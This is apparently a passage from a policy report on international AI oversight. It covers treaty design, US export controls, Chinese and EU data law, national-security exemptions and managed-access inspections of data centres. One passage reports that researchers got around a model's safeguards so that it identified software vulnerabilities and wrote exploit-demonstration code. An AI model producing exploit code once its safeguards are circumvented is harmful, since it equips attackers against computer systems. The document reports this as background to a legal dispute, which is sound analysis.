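The 1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons is the best-known security agreement with unequal duties. It recognises five nuclear-weapon states, those that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. All other members promise never to acquire nuclear weapons and accept international inspection of their nuclear material, while the five allow inspection only of the civilian facilities they choose to offer. In return, the non-nuclear members can share in peaceful nuclear technology, and the treaty commits its members to negotiate in good faith on disarmament.

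Many members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty complain that they have kept their promise not to acquire nuclear weapons while the five recognized nuclear states still have theirs. India called the treaty discriminatory, never joined it, and tested a nuclear device in 1974. It now has more sovereign AI projects than any other country in the CNAS index, and it would probably notice the same inequality in an AI treaty.

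The comparison with nuclear inspection doesn't fit a body that only tests frontier models and inspects the largest data centres. Its inspectors would mostly visit the states that lead in AI, whereas nuclear inspectors mostly visit states without nuclear weapons.

A limit on training could eventually hold back states without frontier laboratories. Suppose members agree never to use more than 10²⁶ operations in a training run, but the leaders may keep using models they have already trained above that limit. South Korea would lose nothing at first. If its largest training run grew fourfold every year from 2 × 10²⁴ operations, it would reach the limit in just under three years. From then on, the treaty would protect the leaders' advantage.

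An unequal treaty can leave the weaker side better off. A state without nuclear weapons is safer if its neighbours don't build them, and a state without frontier AI may be safer if fewer countries can train dangerous models. But members who think a treaty is unfair have less reason to stay in it. Designers could apply the treaty's limit to models already in use and set a date for reviewing it. They could also promise access to advanced models, although a supplier can withdraw access overnight, as the United States briefly did to foreign users of Anthropic's models in June 2026.

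### Starting without the United States and China

Middle powers have created security treaties without the leading states before. In 2017, 122 states adopted a treaty banning nuclear weapons, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it. The Landmines Convention also lacks the United States, Russia and China, but it achieved more because many of its members had mines to destroy. An AI body of middle powers that tried to limit frontier training would be more like the nuclear ban, because its members would hold at most about a tenth of the relevant computing power, according to CNAS's figures.

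They could do much more with open-weight models, which anyone can test without the developer's permission. At one byte per parameter, Kimi K3's weights take 2.8 terabytes. An H200 chip has 140 gigabytes of memory, so 20 chips could barely hold the model, and somewhat more could run it. Several middle powers already have far more chips than that. The members would also be testing models they rely on, since Meta's Llama is the base for 14 of the 25 national projects that disclose one. Chinese models now appear in six countries. The body could warn users about a dangerous model, but it could not recall copies already in circulation.

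States without frontier laboratories would have to put pressure on companies to let them examine private models. The European Union already imposes legal obligations on companies that offer general-purpose models there. A larger group of states could refuse to buy a model for public services until its own testers had examined it. According to CNAS, the countries in its index produce 90 per cent of economic output outside the United States and China, so few companies would want to lose them as a market. But such a rule would cover only models offered for sale, and the US government could respond with tariffs or by withholding chip licences.

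Members could inspect data centres on their own territory, including those that American companies own. This would tell them little about training in the United States or China. Inspections would matter more if those two countries later agreed on a limit, because it would then be harder to evade the limit by training secretly in other countries. But the host countries would bear the burden before any such agreement, and some customers might move to a country outside the group.

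The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan have another source of influence, because frontier AI depends on chips, memory or manufacturing equipment that they supply. Together they could do more to slow frontier training than you would expect from their own computing power. But they rely on the United States for much of their security, so they are unlikely to use that influence against Washington. Most countries don't recognise Taiwan as a state, which would make it difficult to include in a treaty.

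A middle-power body could realistically begin with open-weight models and incident reports. Britain and India have much of the necessary expertise, and Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 gives it a chance to recruit others. Washington would have less reason to oppose such a body than one that claimed authority over American companies, though its sanctions on the International Criminal Court show that it is willing to punish institutions it rejects. The founders would have to decide how much to settle before the United States and China join. If they fix the voting rules and inspection powers early, those two countries could complain, as smaller states do now, that others wrote the rules without them.

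## Whether the law allows the access

A developer willing to admit international inspectors may still break the law by doing so. American export controls treat some conversations inside the United States as exports. Chinese law forbids companies from handing certain data to foreign authorities without approval, and European law restricts sending personal data to international organisations. Lawmakers wrote these rules without AI inspectors in mind, but they have accommodated other kinds of inspector before.

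### What counts as an export

The main American rules are the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers. Sending or taking an item out of the United States is an export. Sending an American item from one foreign country to another is a re-export, so an inspectorate needs a new legal check to move an American file from its Geneva office to its Nairobi office.

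Under the deemed-export rule, a laboratory in San Francisco that releases controlled technology or source code to a Brazilian inspector has exported it to Brazil. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the relevant country is the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. The same release at the laboratory's London office would be a deemed re-export.

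BIS explained in 2016 that briefly seeing an item is not necessarily a "release", because the inspection has to reveal the technology. An inspector who walks past a rack of chips has probably not received any technology, whereas one who reads the training code has. The EAR also define "foreign person" to include international organisations, so giving a file to an international oversight body is a transfer to a foreign person even if the employee who receives it is American.

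Most exports need no licence. To find out whether a particular inspection does, a laboratory's lawyers could work through these questions:

1. What will the inspector receive? Weights, source code, an explanation of a method, the model's answers and a pass-or-fail result may each have a different legal status.
2. Is it already public? Weights that anyone can download generally fall outside the EAR.
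3. Does handing it over count as an export, a re-export or a release?
4. Does the item, the inspector's nationality, her employer, the destination or the likely use trigger a licence requirement? BIS may also have imposed one by private letter.
5. If so, does an exception apply, or must the laboratory apply for a licence?

For model weights, the answer to the fourth question has changed repeatedly. In January 2025 the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule created a worldwide licence requirement for the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, with an exception for companies based in close allies. The rule did not cover published weights. On 13 May, two days before most companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. Harvard Law Review calls the rule rescinded, while Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department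 Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) refers only to a policy of non-enforcement. The chip rule of November 2026 formally cancelled it.

That appears to leave no general licence requirement specific to model weights. Older restrictions still apply to embargoed countries, blacklisted organisations, and weapons or military-intelligence uses.

Sharing a model's answers may require permission even when sharing the model does not. According to Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (2026), a test for chemical, biological, nuclear or cyber abilities could release controlled information to whoever runs it. Any answer that counted as technical data about weapons would fall under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), a separate and stricter set of State Department rules. A safety body would most want to run tests of these abilities, and a laboratory can't always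 know in advance what the model will produce.

### The order of June 2026

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of one model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small group of partners could use it, for finding and repairing weaknesses in computer systems. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) records that the US government and the UK AI Security Institute had helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch.

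American officials then learned that researchers at Amazon had found a way around those safeguards. Their method got Fable to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic replied in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that every model it tested, including much weaker ones, could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic made this comparison itself, and the government did not publish its own.

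On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. He required an individual licence before any export, re-export or domestic transfer of either model "to any destination worldwide" or to any foreign person, and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to a Bloomberg report in Business Standard. BIS calls this an "is informed" letter because it privately informs one company that it needs a licence. Commerce had often sent such letters about chip exports to China, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) calls the breadth of this one unprecedented.

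Mayer Brown identifies two legal grounds in the letter:

- The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets Commerce place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. An export-control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used this power before, according to the Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).
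- Section 744.22(b) of the EAR lets BIS require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

The second ground is a poor fit for the order because Section 744.22 concerns a short list of countries, while Lutnick's requirement applied equally to a British civil servant and a Russian intelligence officer.

Lawyers also doubted that using the models was an export. Both ran on servers that Anthropic controlled, and users saw only their replies. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS had said that remote access to software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Mayer Brown adds that a bill before Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give BIS authority over remote access, which suggests that its sponsors thought BIS lacked it.

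The Commerce Department could argue that access may amount to a slow transfer of the technology, because a rival can use the model's replies to train its own model, a process called distillation. Harvard Law Review finds this argument unpersuasive because the deemed-export rule excludes object code, the machine-readable form of a program, even though engineers can laboriously work back from it to the source code.

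Four members of Congress, two from each party, asked Lutnick in a letter whether his department had followed the interagency and public-notice steps that the 2018 act requires before it controls an emerging technology (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026).

No court settled these questions. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing that the order exceeded Commerce's authority. Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026) reports that the company dropped the case once access returned. A laboratory therefore can't safely assume that letting a foreign inspector question a model is outside the EAR, even though BIS's older opinions support that view.

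### Who lost access, and how it returned

Lutnick's letter restricted only foreigners, but Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including American customers.

*Three administration theories of AI sovereignty*, from the newsletter Consensus Drift, reports that the shutdown extended to the UK AI Security Institute, which had been evaluating the models. It cites no source, and Anthropic's statement mentions the Institute only as a tester before the launch. But the EAR count foreign governments and their agencies as foreign persons, so nothing in the reported wording would have exempted the Institute.

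The British government reportedly asked the White House for an exemption and was told there was "zero chance", according to The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) says that Anthropic offered the European Union access to Mythos in early June, after weeks of negotiation, and that the EU lost it days later. Three diplomatic sources told Reuters that leaders at a Group of Seven summit discussed a scheme to give "trusted partners" access to advanced American models, according to *Donald Trump and G7 leaders discuss AI access deal for trusted allies*, by Rose, Rinke and Payne.

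On 26 June Lutnick lifted the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations, all American. On 30 June Commerce lifted the controls on both models, and Anthropic restored Fable to users worldwide the next day. Anthropic was still coordinating with the government on its international partners' access to Mythos.

Anthropic had meanwhile trained a filter that it said blocked the Amazon technique more than 99 per cent of the time. It also promised the American government early access to important new models and their safeguards, staff to help with testing, and prompt reports of serious misuse. The published commitments contain nothing similar for foreign testing institutes. According to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026), it remained unclear what Anthropic had changed to address the concern about foreign nationals.

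The end of the controls did not guarantee access either. In September Anthropic reportedly left the UK Institute out of pre-release testing of Mythos 5.1 while giving the model to similar American organisations, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. Nobody had confirmed the reason. The British government replied that the Institute still worked with Anthropic and had just tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. An international body would therefore need the law to permit developers to give it access and, unless it is content to depend on their goodwill, to require them to do so.

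### Licences for a team of many nationalities

An international body with staff from thirty countries would have lost access on 12 June along with everyone else. Even without an emergency order, ordinary licensing could make its work very slow. According to Just Security, each application for a deemed-export licence covers one foreign person and includes a résumé, and that person must stay away from the controlled work until BIS decides. Some exceptions cover nationals of partner countries, but no comparable exception covers Chinese nationals. If the work involves ITAR data, the policy is to refuse licences for Chinese nationals.

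Suppose that ten foreign inspectors each need a licence to see controlled technology at four American laboratories. If each laboratory has to apply separately, that means 40 applications. If every inspector has a 90 per cent chance of approval before a given visit, and the decisions are independent, the chance that the whole team can go is

0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35,

or about one in three. The body could send whoever had clearance, but then the licensing office of the inspected state would in effect be choosing the inspectors.

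Lutnick's second letter contains a better model. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that he dropped the licence requirement for the approved organisations "and their foreign national employees", and for Anthropic's own foreign staff. Permission depended on a worker's employer rather than their nationality. A similar clause could name an international inspectorate once and cover everyone it assigns to a visit.

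Washington would have reason to hesitate, because the approved organisations were American and easy to prosecute, while international officials usually have some legal immunity. It might ask for vetting in return. For some transfers, the ITAR already let a company screen employees for "substantive contacts" with certain countries, such as regular travel there or continuing business ties, without rejecting them for nationality alone. Just Security recommends adapting this screening for laboratories and logging each person's prompts and the model's outputs. Inspectors could also use the logs to show whether a visit had released anything controlled.

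American laboratories have their own interest in such a system. Just Security cites an estimate that, as of July 2023, about 70 per cent of leading AI researchers in the United States were born or educated abroad. A rule strict enough to exclude every foreign inspector would probably also exclude many of the people who build the models.

### Data, secrecy and privacy law

Export controls restrict transfers of technology, and other laws protect personal data, state secrets or commercial information. An inspection may have to satisfy several of these laws at once. The table shows how each law usually affects a visit that no treaty covers.

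| Law | What it affects | Usual effect without a treaty |
|---|---|---|
| US bulk-data rule | Large sets of Americans' personal data | Permits most visits; may block access by people working for China or Russia |
| China's Data Security Law, article 31 | "Important data" leaving China | Delays |
| China's Data Security Law, article 36 | Data requested by foreign judicial or law-enforcement bodies | Blocks until the authorities approve |
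| China's state-secrets law | Anything officials have classified | Blocks, unless the authorities approve |
| China's technology-export rules | Listed technologies, some of them AI | Delays if restricted, blocks if prohibited |
| EU data-protection law | Personal data sent to an international body | Delays until there are safeguards |
| EU trade-secret law | Confidential business information | Permits, if the owner consents or the law requires disclosure |

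The US Justice Department's bulk-data rule took effect in April 2025. As issued, it restricts deals that would give six "countries of concern", including China and Russia, access to sensitive data on many Americans. The thresholds are low, starting at more than 100 people for human genomic data and more than 10,000 for health or financial records, and they apply even if names are removed. A laboratory's training data could easily exceed them.

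The rule is still a smaller obstacle than it looks. It covers commercial arrangements, such as selling data or hiring a supplier, so an official inspection may fall outside it. It also treats people differently than the EAR does. A Chinese citizen who lives in Geneva and works for an international body is not covered because of his citizenship alone, but an employee of the Chinese government seconded to that body would be. The most useful provision exempts transactions required or authorised by federal law or by an international agreement to which the United States is a party. The rule's examples include agreements on civil aviation and the World Health Organization. An AI treaty could qualify for the same exemption, but a summit declaration probably could not.

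Chinese law leaves more to officials' discretion. Article 31 of the 2021 Data Security Law provides for security controls on the export of important data, meaning data whose leak could harm national security, the economy or public health. Viewing such data remotely from abroad counts as exporting it. A security assessment normally takes up to 45 working days, and officials can extend it. Inspectors could avoid much of the delay by working on the laboratory's premises and leaving with only a short finding.

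Article 36, the harder problem, bars anyone in China from giving data stored there to a foreign judicial or law-enforcement body without the Chinese authorities' approval, with fines of up to five million yuan in serious cases. A scientific panel is clearly not such a body, but Chinese officials might decide that an inspectorate that rules on breaches is one. The article also requires them to handle foreign requests under the treaties China has joined, or on the basis of equality and reciprocity, so a treaty that binds the United States equally would fit the text quite well.

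The state-secrets law, revised in 2024, gives the government a firmer veto, because officials can classify scientific and technological information, which then cannot be released to foreigners without their approval. China also keeps a catalogue of technologies whose export it prohibits or restricts, and in 2020 it added some AI techniques, including personalised recommendation and interactive interfaces. Under a separate export-control law of the same year, giving a controlled item to a foreign organisation or individual can count as an export, much like a deemed export under American law. A foreign inspector in China could therefore face the same legal problem as one in the United States.

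European law is the easiest of the three to plan for because the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has rules for transfers to international organisations. The European Commission can declare that an organisation protects personal data adequately, as it did in 2025 for the European Patent Organisation, the first such decision for an international body. A binding agreement between public bodies can also provide the required safeguards. Anonymous data needs neither, but a laboratory can't assume its model is anonymous just because the weights are numbers. The European Data Protection Board concluded in December 2024 that regulators must judge case by case whether a model trained on personal data is anonymous.

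Trade secrets are less of a legal obstacle. The owner can consent to disclosure, and the EU's Trade Secrets Directive does not override laws that require companies to give information to public authorities. Passing that information on is harder. The EU's AI Act lets the Commission and member states share confidential information with regulators in other countries under confidentiality agreements, but it does not mention sharing with international organisations. An international oversight body would need a further legal basis to receive the EU's files.

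### How a statute or treaty can make room

The United States already has an export exception for international inspectors. License Exception GOV, in section 740.11 of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), covers three international inspectorates as well as governments.

The law allows exports of certain items to the International Atomic Energy Agency and its European counterpart, Euratom, for official nuclear safeguards work. The agencies can take the equipment to other countries if they keep control of it and return it when they no longer need it.

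The part on chemical weapons is closer to what AI inspectors would need. It covers equipment for the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons and technology that foreign inspectors learn about at an American site. This includes what they see, what the site's staff tell them, and what they later apply abroad from their own experience. Without this provision, a conversation between staff and a foreign inspector could have been an illegal deemed export. The exception requires strict protection of confidential business information and does not let inspectors export the samples they collect in the United States.

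Neither part of section 740.11 would cover an AI body, because it names its beneficiaries. It was also built around equipment and industrial sites, so it leaves open whether asking a model a question releases anything. An AI equivalent might read:

> A developer may, without a licence, give the Organisation's inspectors access to a covered model, its weights, source code and outputs, and related technology, as far as an inspection under the Agreement requires. This permission covers every inspector, of any nationality, on the list the Organisation has sent to the Secretary of Commerce. It does not allow anyone to remove a copy of the weights from the site. It applies despite any licence requirement the Secretary imposes on an individual developer. The Secretary may suspend an inspection for up to 14 days if she gives the Organisation her reasons.

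The list lets Washington object to an individual before a visit without processing forty applications. The ban on removing weights serves the same purpose as the rule on chemical samples. Mentioning outputs settles the dispute that nobody resolved in June, at least for inspections.

The last two sentences would be the hardest to negotiate. Licence exceptions do not normally override end-use controls like those Lutnick cited, so without the fourth sentence another letter could stop every inspection overnight. An American negotiator would reply that the government must be able to act quickly when it discovers a danger. One compromise is to allow a short suspension if the government gives reasons, though a laboratory could change a lot in 14 days. A broader right to refuse would belong in the treaty's national-security exemption.

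An exception in the EAR would still cover only what Commerce controls. The State Department would have to write a matching exception for ITAR data, and classified information would need separate permission. The Justice Department would need to do little if the inspections were based on a treaty.

The Commerce Department could adopt its part quickly by regulation, without Congress, but a later administration could reverse it. A new administration abandoned the AI Diffusion Rule after only four months. A statute would be harder to undo and could also impose the duty to give access. A treaty would give other states grounds to complain if Washington withdrew its permission, though American courts might not enforce it without a statute.

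China and the EU would have to change their own rules too, and neither the United States nor China is likely to go first. The treaty could solve this by requiring each government to adopt its legal exceptions before ratifying, with all the exceptions taking effect on the same day.

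## Drafting the national-security exemption

Even a government that changed its laws to admit inspectors would want to bar them permanently from some buildings. It would ask for a national-security exemption in the treaty, and so would many governments that support oversight. How much the agreement could still achieve would depend on what the exemption covers and who decides when it applies.

### What current AI agreements leave out

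The European Union's AI Act has a fairly narrow exemption. Article 2(3), reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2*, excludes AI systems sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The exclusion applies whether an army or a private contractor runs the system.

The exemption's scope depends mainly on the word "exclusively". A targeting program sold only to armies falls outside the Act, but a chatbot sold to both the public and a defence ministry does not. The chatbot's developer must comply with the Act, although the ministry's own military use remains exempt. The exemption covers AI systems, while the Act puts separate duties on the general-purpose models inside them, so a developer is unlikely to escape those duties by finding one military customer. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 24*, from the Act's preamble, justifies the military exclusion on the grounds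 that the EU treaties treat defence separately and that public international law is a more suitable framework for it.

The exemption's boundary is less clear than its wording suggests. According to a Verfassungsblog commentary, national security is hard to separate from public security, which the Act does cover. Software that looks for terrorists could serve either. The commentary also describes a conflict with earlier European case law. In 2020 the EU's Court of Justice held that EU law still applies when a state orders telecommunications companies to pass data to its intelligence services. A future ruling could narrow the AI exemption in the same way.

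The Council of Europe, a separate human-rights organisation of 46 states, opened its Framework Convention on AI for signature in September 2024. Under article 3, a party need not apply the convention to activities related to protecting its national-security interests. The European Commission's *COM(2025)265* (2025) notes that those activities must still respect human-rights law and democratic institutions, and that the convention does not cover national defence. Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) calls the national-security clause a blanket exemption. "Related to" is much broader than "exclusively", since a government could argue that a whole data centre is related to national security because one customer is an intelligence agency. The human-rights condition is an improvement on a bare exclusion, but the convention gives no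 court or inspector the power to check whether states meet it.

The convention also exempts research on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. This exemption may suit a human-rights treaty, but it would not work in an agreement on frontier training, because training happens before release.

When United Nations member states created the scientific panel on AI and the Global Dialogue in 2025, they limited both to the non-military domain. This exclusion is defined by subject and doesn't specify how to treat a model that both hospitals and armies use. The panel can presumably report that a commercial model is good at breaking into computers, a capability with military uses, but it can't study what armies do with such a model.

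Excluding military AI has not led states to agree on non-military AI. According to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), a General Assembly committee voted 79 to 57, with 47 abstentions, in November 2026 to approve a Russian draft on the UN's role in discussing non-military AI, over objections from the United States and the European Union. The full Assembly was due to consider the draft in December.

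### The separate track for military AI

Supporters of these exclusions can argue that military AI belongs in a separate forum. The UN has several such forums, and most of its members want them to do more. On 1 December 2025 the General Assembly adopted a resolution on AI in the military domain by 167 votes to 5, according to the United Nations. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* reports that the United States, which had supported a similar text in 2024, voted against this one with Burundi, Israel, North Korea and Russia. American diplomats said the resolution risked leading towards a global governance regime.

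The same day, the UN General Assembly passed *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025) by 164 votes to 6, with 7 abstentions. Its *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), which demanded that humans keep control of the command systems of nuclear weapons, had less support and passed by 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions. The United States, Russia, Britain and France voted against it. The American, British and French governments had promised in 2022 to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, so they probably did not object to the principle itself.

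Klare's *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (2026) reports that the resolution on the military domain led to three days of informal exchanges in Geneva in June 2026, the first UN gathering of its kind. In October the UN's disarmament research institute launched a forum on military AI and began work on voluntary guidelines for industry. ETV Bharat's *New UN Initiative Will Aim To Tackle The Military Uses Of AI* (2026) reports that the centre running both had received money from all five recognised nuclear powers. In November around 100 countries wanted rules on weapons that act with little or no human oversight. Africanews' *Nations agree to further talks on regulating AI 'killer robots and drones'* (2026) reports that the talks ended with a promise of up to two more years of discussion and no commitment to binding rules. The understanding on military decisions that Bessent described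 after the Shenzhen meeting also lacks inspectors.

Military AI would, for now, be addressed only through talks if an oversight treaty excluded it. Excluding it may still be worthwhile, because the states with the most advanced military AI would probably refuse to join otherwise. But the drafters should not assume that another body is overseeing military AI.

### One model, two kinds of user

Military and civilian users can share the same AI product, whereas a chemical weapon and a pesticide are different products even if the same factory could make both. A laboratory can sell the same weights to a bank and an air force, and both may run them in one data centre.

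A dispute in 2026 between the Pentagon and Anthropic showed how closely the two uses are connected. Anthropic had signed a contract worth up to $200 million with the Pentagon in 2025, and its Claude models, including versions it had adapted for national-security customers, ran on classified networks. The Pentagon then demanded the right to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said he would label the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic challenged the label in court, and the first rulings were mixed.

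Trump gave the Pentagon six months to phase out Claude, which suggests how far it had become part of military work. Hegseth at first declared that no military contractor could do business with Anthropic. Taken literally, this would have barred cloud companies that work for the military from providing the data centres Anthropic needs to serve its ordinary customers.

If the Pentagon would not accept conditions on military use from an American supplier, it is very unlikely to accept them from an international body, so a treaty will probably have to exempt military use. But the dispute was about how the customer used the model, and testing a model before anyone buys it doesn't restrict its use. Inspectors could test the ordinary version of Claude and learn a good deal about the military version without entering a classified network. They would learn less if the laboratory had removed safeguards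 or added secret training data for the government.

### Four designs and their precedents

Excluding a whole category is the easiest design to agree on, because nobody has to argue about particular buildings and intelligence agencies don't have to reveal which ones they use. The wording is difficult, however. An exemption for anything "exclusively military" keeps shared models and data centres under oversight, while one for anything "related to national security" could exempt almost all of them.

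Under **a self-judging exception**, the treaty covers every facility, but the host can refuse an inspection when it thinks it must. The United States wrote one into its 1998 act implementing the Chemical Weapons Convention. The president may deny any inspection of an American facility if he determines that the inspection may threaten national security. The convention gives hosts no such right. In a challenge inspection, a host that gives less than full access must make every reasonable effort to resolve the suspicion another way.

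The US Senate set 28 conditions when it approved the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997. One banned sending samples abroad, since a chemical sample can reveal a company's formula. The convention requires off-site analysis by at least two approved laboratories. American laboratories could do the work, but a state that suspected the United States might not trust their results. An AI treaty would face the same argument over chip logs and test records.

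No president is known to have refused an inspection under the act. The power has not been seriously tested, because no state requested a challenge inspection in at least the convention's first 25 years. Other members can also vote to block such an inspection. Critics warned that other countries would copy the American terms. Few appear to have written an equivalent power of refusal into their own laws, though any government that wanted to turn inspectors away could point to the American example.

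A self-judging exception can help win over a reluctant legislature and may then never be used. Drafters can also make it less absolute. World Trade Organization rules let a member take action "which it considers necessary" for its essential security. In 2019 a panel ruled that it could check whether there was a war or other emergency, a view the United States rejects. An AI treaty would have to say explicitly whether a state's use of the exception can be reviewed. It could leave the decision to the host but require written notice, a time limit and a published count of refusals.

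With **a list of declared sites**, a state decides what to exempt before inspections begin. Under a safeguards agreement in force since 1980, the United States gives the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) a list of nuclear facilities that leaves out those with "direct national security significance". The agency chooses which listed facilities to inspect, and has chosen only a small share. Operators know in advance that inspectors may come, so they can move secret work elsewhere or prepare to protect it. Other states can see the list and ask why a particular site is missing. But the host state writes the list and would leave a secret project off it.

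**Managed access** lets inspectors into a sensitive place but limits what they can learn there. In its Additional Protocol, a further agreement with the IAEA in force since 2009, the United States accepted the standard text that the agency offers to all states, except where it would give inspectors access to activities of direct national-security significance. The United States also kept the right to manage access to such activities, so it can give inspectors limited access to a site instead of full access or none.

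Managed access is in the standard text, and more than 140 states have a protocol in force. The national-security exclusion did not spread to states without nuclear weapons, which must accept the standard measures in full. The other four recognised nuclear powers negotiated narrower protocols of their own. The American exclusion caused little trouble because the IAEA doesn't need to prove that a nuclear-armed state isn't secretly building a bomb. AI inspectors, however, would mainly visit the leading states, so if the United States obtained an exclusion, China would demand the same one, as would every country with a classified data hall.

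### How managed access works

The Chemical Weapons Convention lists measures that a host may take during a challenge inspection. The host may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It may limit chemical analysis to checking for listed substances. It may also limit how many buildings inspectors enter, so long as the inspectors choose which ones.

In a data centre, a visit could go like this:

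1. The inspectors put their question in writing, for example whether a hall contains more than 10,000 chips.
2. The host says what it wants to cover, such as customer labels, screens and the wiring between racks.
3. The inspectors walk through the hall and count the covered racks.
4. They pick some servers at random, and the host opens those far enough to show the type and number of chips.
5. If the host refuses to open one, it must offer other evidence.
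6. The report records the answer, what the inspectors were unable to see, and whether that left the question open.

Random choice protects most of the hall while making large-scale cheating risky. Suppose that the hall has 1,250 servers of eight chips each, and that the host has secretly put more powerful chips in a tenth of them. If inspectors open 50 servers, the chance that they miss all the altered ones is about

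0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 0.005,

or one in 200. If the host has altered only one server in fifty, the chance of missing them rises to about 36 per cent, but cheating on that scale would add little computing power.

Managed access has drawbacks that its supporters sometimes understate. A covered rack still reveals its size and cooling needs, and repeated visits reveal how a classified project is growing. The host also needs time to prepare, and the convention gives it up to 108 hours after inspectors arrive in the country before it must let them inside the perimeter. Traces of a banned substance may remain in a chemical plant for longer than that, but a data centre's operator can stop a training job and wipe a log in minutes. An AI treaty would need a shorter delay, or records that the host could not alter in the meantime.

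### A data centre with one classified hall

Suppose an agreement limits training runs to 10²⁷ operations. A data centre has 100,000 chips, each of which can perform at most 10¹⁵ operations per second. Ninety thousand serve companies and the public, and the other 10,000 run classified work in a separate hall. At full speed, the classified hall would take a little over three years to reach the limit, while the whole data centre would take 116 days.

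| Design | What inspectors can conclude | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| Exclusion of anything "related to" national security | Nothing, if the host exempts the whole building | A forbidden run on all 100,000 chips |
| Exclusion of "exclusively" military systems | The 90,000 civilian chips comply | A classified hall much larger than the host admits |
| Self-judging exception, which the host uses for the hall | The civilian chips comply, and the host has refused a visit | As above, though others know about the refusal |
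| List of declared sites that leaves out the hall | The civilian chips comply | As above, with no refusal to draw attention to it |
| Managed access to the hall | The hall has about 10,000 chips and can't soon reach the limit alone | Smaller runs, or a run shared with chips elsewhere |

The table assumes that inspectors can tell what the civilian chips are doing, which is itself difficult. It also shows why the size of the classified hall matters so much. Without a visit, inspectors have only the operator's word that the hall holds a tenth of the chips. If power records suggested that the building held between 75,000 and 150,000 chips, inspectors who had counted 90,000 civilian ones could not tell whether the hall held none or 60,000. With 60,000 chips, the hall could reach the limit in about 193 days.

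Inspectors can learn something from a refusal under a self-judging exception only if honest hosts seldom refuse. Suppose they start with a 5 per cent suspicion that a hall is breaking the limit. If a violator would always refuse and an honest host would refuse 30 per cent of the time, a refusal raises the suspicion to about 15 per cent. If every government routinely refuses all visits to classified halls, the suspicion stays at 5 per cent. An exception that states use often therefore protects violators better than one they use rarely.

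### When the exemption empties the agreement

A limit on training stops meaning much once the exempt chips could carry out a forbidden run by themselves. If L is the limit in operations, r the speed of one chip and T the longest time over which a developer would stretch a run, the largest safe number of exempt chips is

N = L ÷ (r × T).

With a limit of 10²⁷ operations, chips that perform 10¹⁵ operations per second and a run of one year (about 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds), N is roughly 32,000 chips. The classified hall, with 10,000 chips, is well below N. If its share of the building grew from a tenth to 40 per cent, it would exceed N. With a limit of 10²⁶ operations, N is about 3,200, and the hall is already too large.

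A treaty that exempted "classified facilities" without a numerical limit would let each government enlarge the exemption by building more of them. A cap on exempt computing power, the same for both leading states, would be harder to stretch and would give neither an obvious advantage. If the cap is expressed as a number of chips, that number has to fall as chips get faster. It also has to apply to a country's total exempt chips, unless inspectors can confirm that separate halls are not sharing work. Otherwise, four halls of 10,000 chips each could fall below the cap individually while exceeding it together. The obstacle is that each government would have to tell the other roughly how much computing its secret services use, or at least admit that it is below the cap.

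A military exemption can undermine an agreement on testing even if no state hides a computing facility. Suppose members must have a model tested before they put it on the market, but models for purely military customers are exempt. A laboratory could deliver a new model to a defence ministry and postpone the test until it wanted to sell the model to the public. By then the model might have been running for a year, long enough for somebody to steal it or for it to cause an accident. A better clause would require tests of the base model before any customer receives it and exempt only what a government adds afterwards.

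This would not help if a laboratory trained the base model in secret for the government from the start. The state's own testers could then test the model and tell the international body only whether it had passed. Other members would have little reason to believe them unless they had already watched the same testers test civilian models.

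## Who staffs the body and how it votes

A government may agree that someone should count the chips in its classified data hall but object to the inspectors, or distrust the council that sent them or the officials who will write the report. International bodies have sometimes given states good reason for such distrust, though states have also sometimes used it as an excuse.

### Inspectors with two employers

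In 1991 the UN Security Council created a special commission, UNSCOM, to find and destroy Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles. Governments lent it most of its inspectors and usually kept paying their salaries. They also supplied intelligence to help the inspectors decide where to look for hidden weapons, and the United States flew a U-2 spy plane for the commission.

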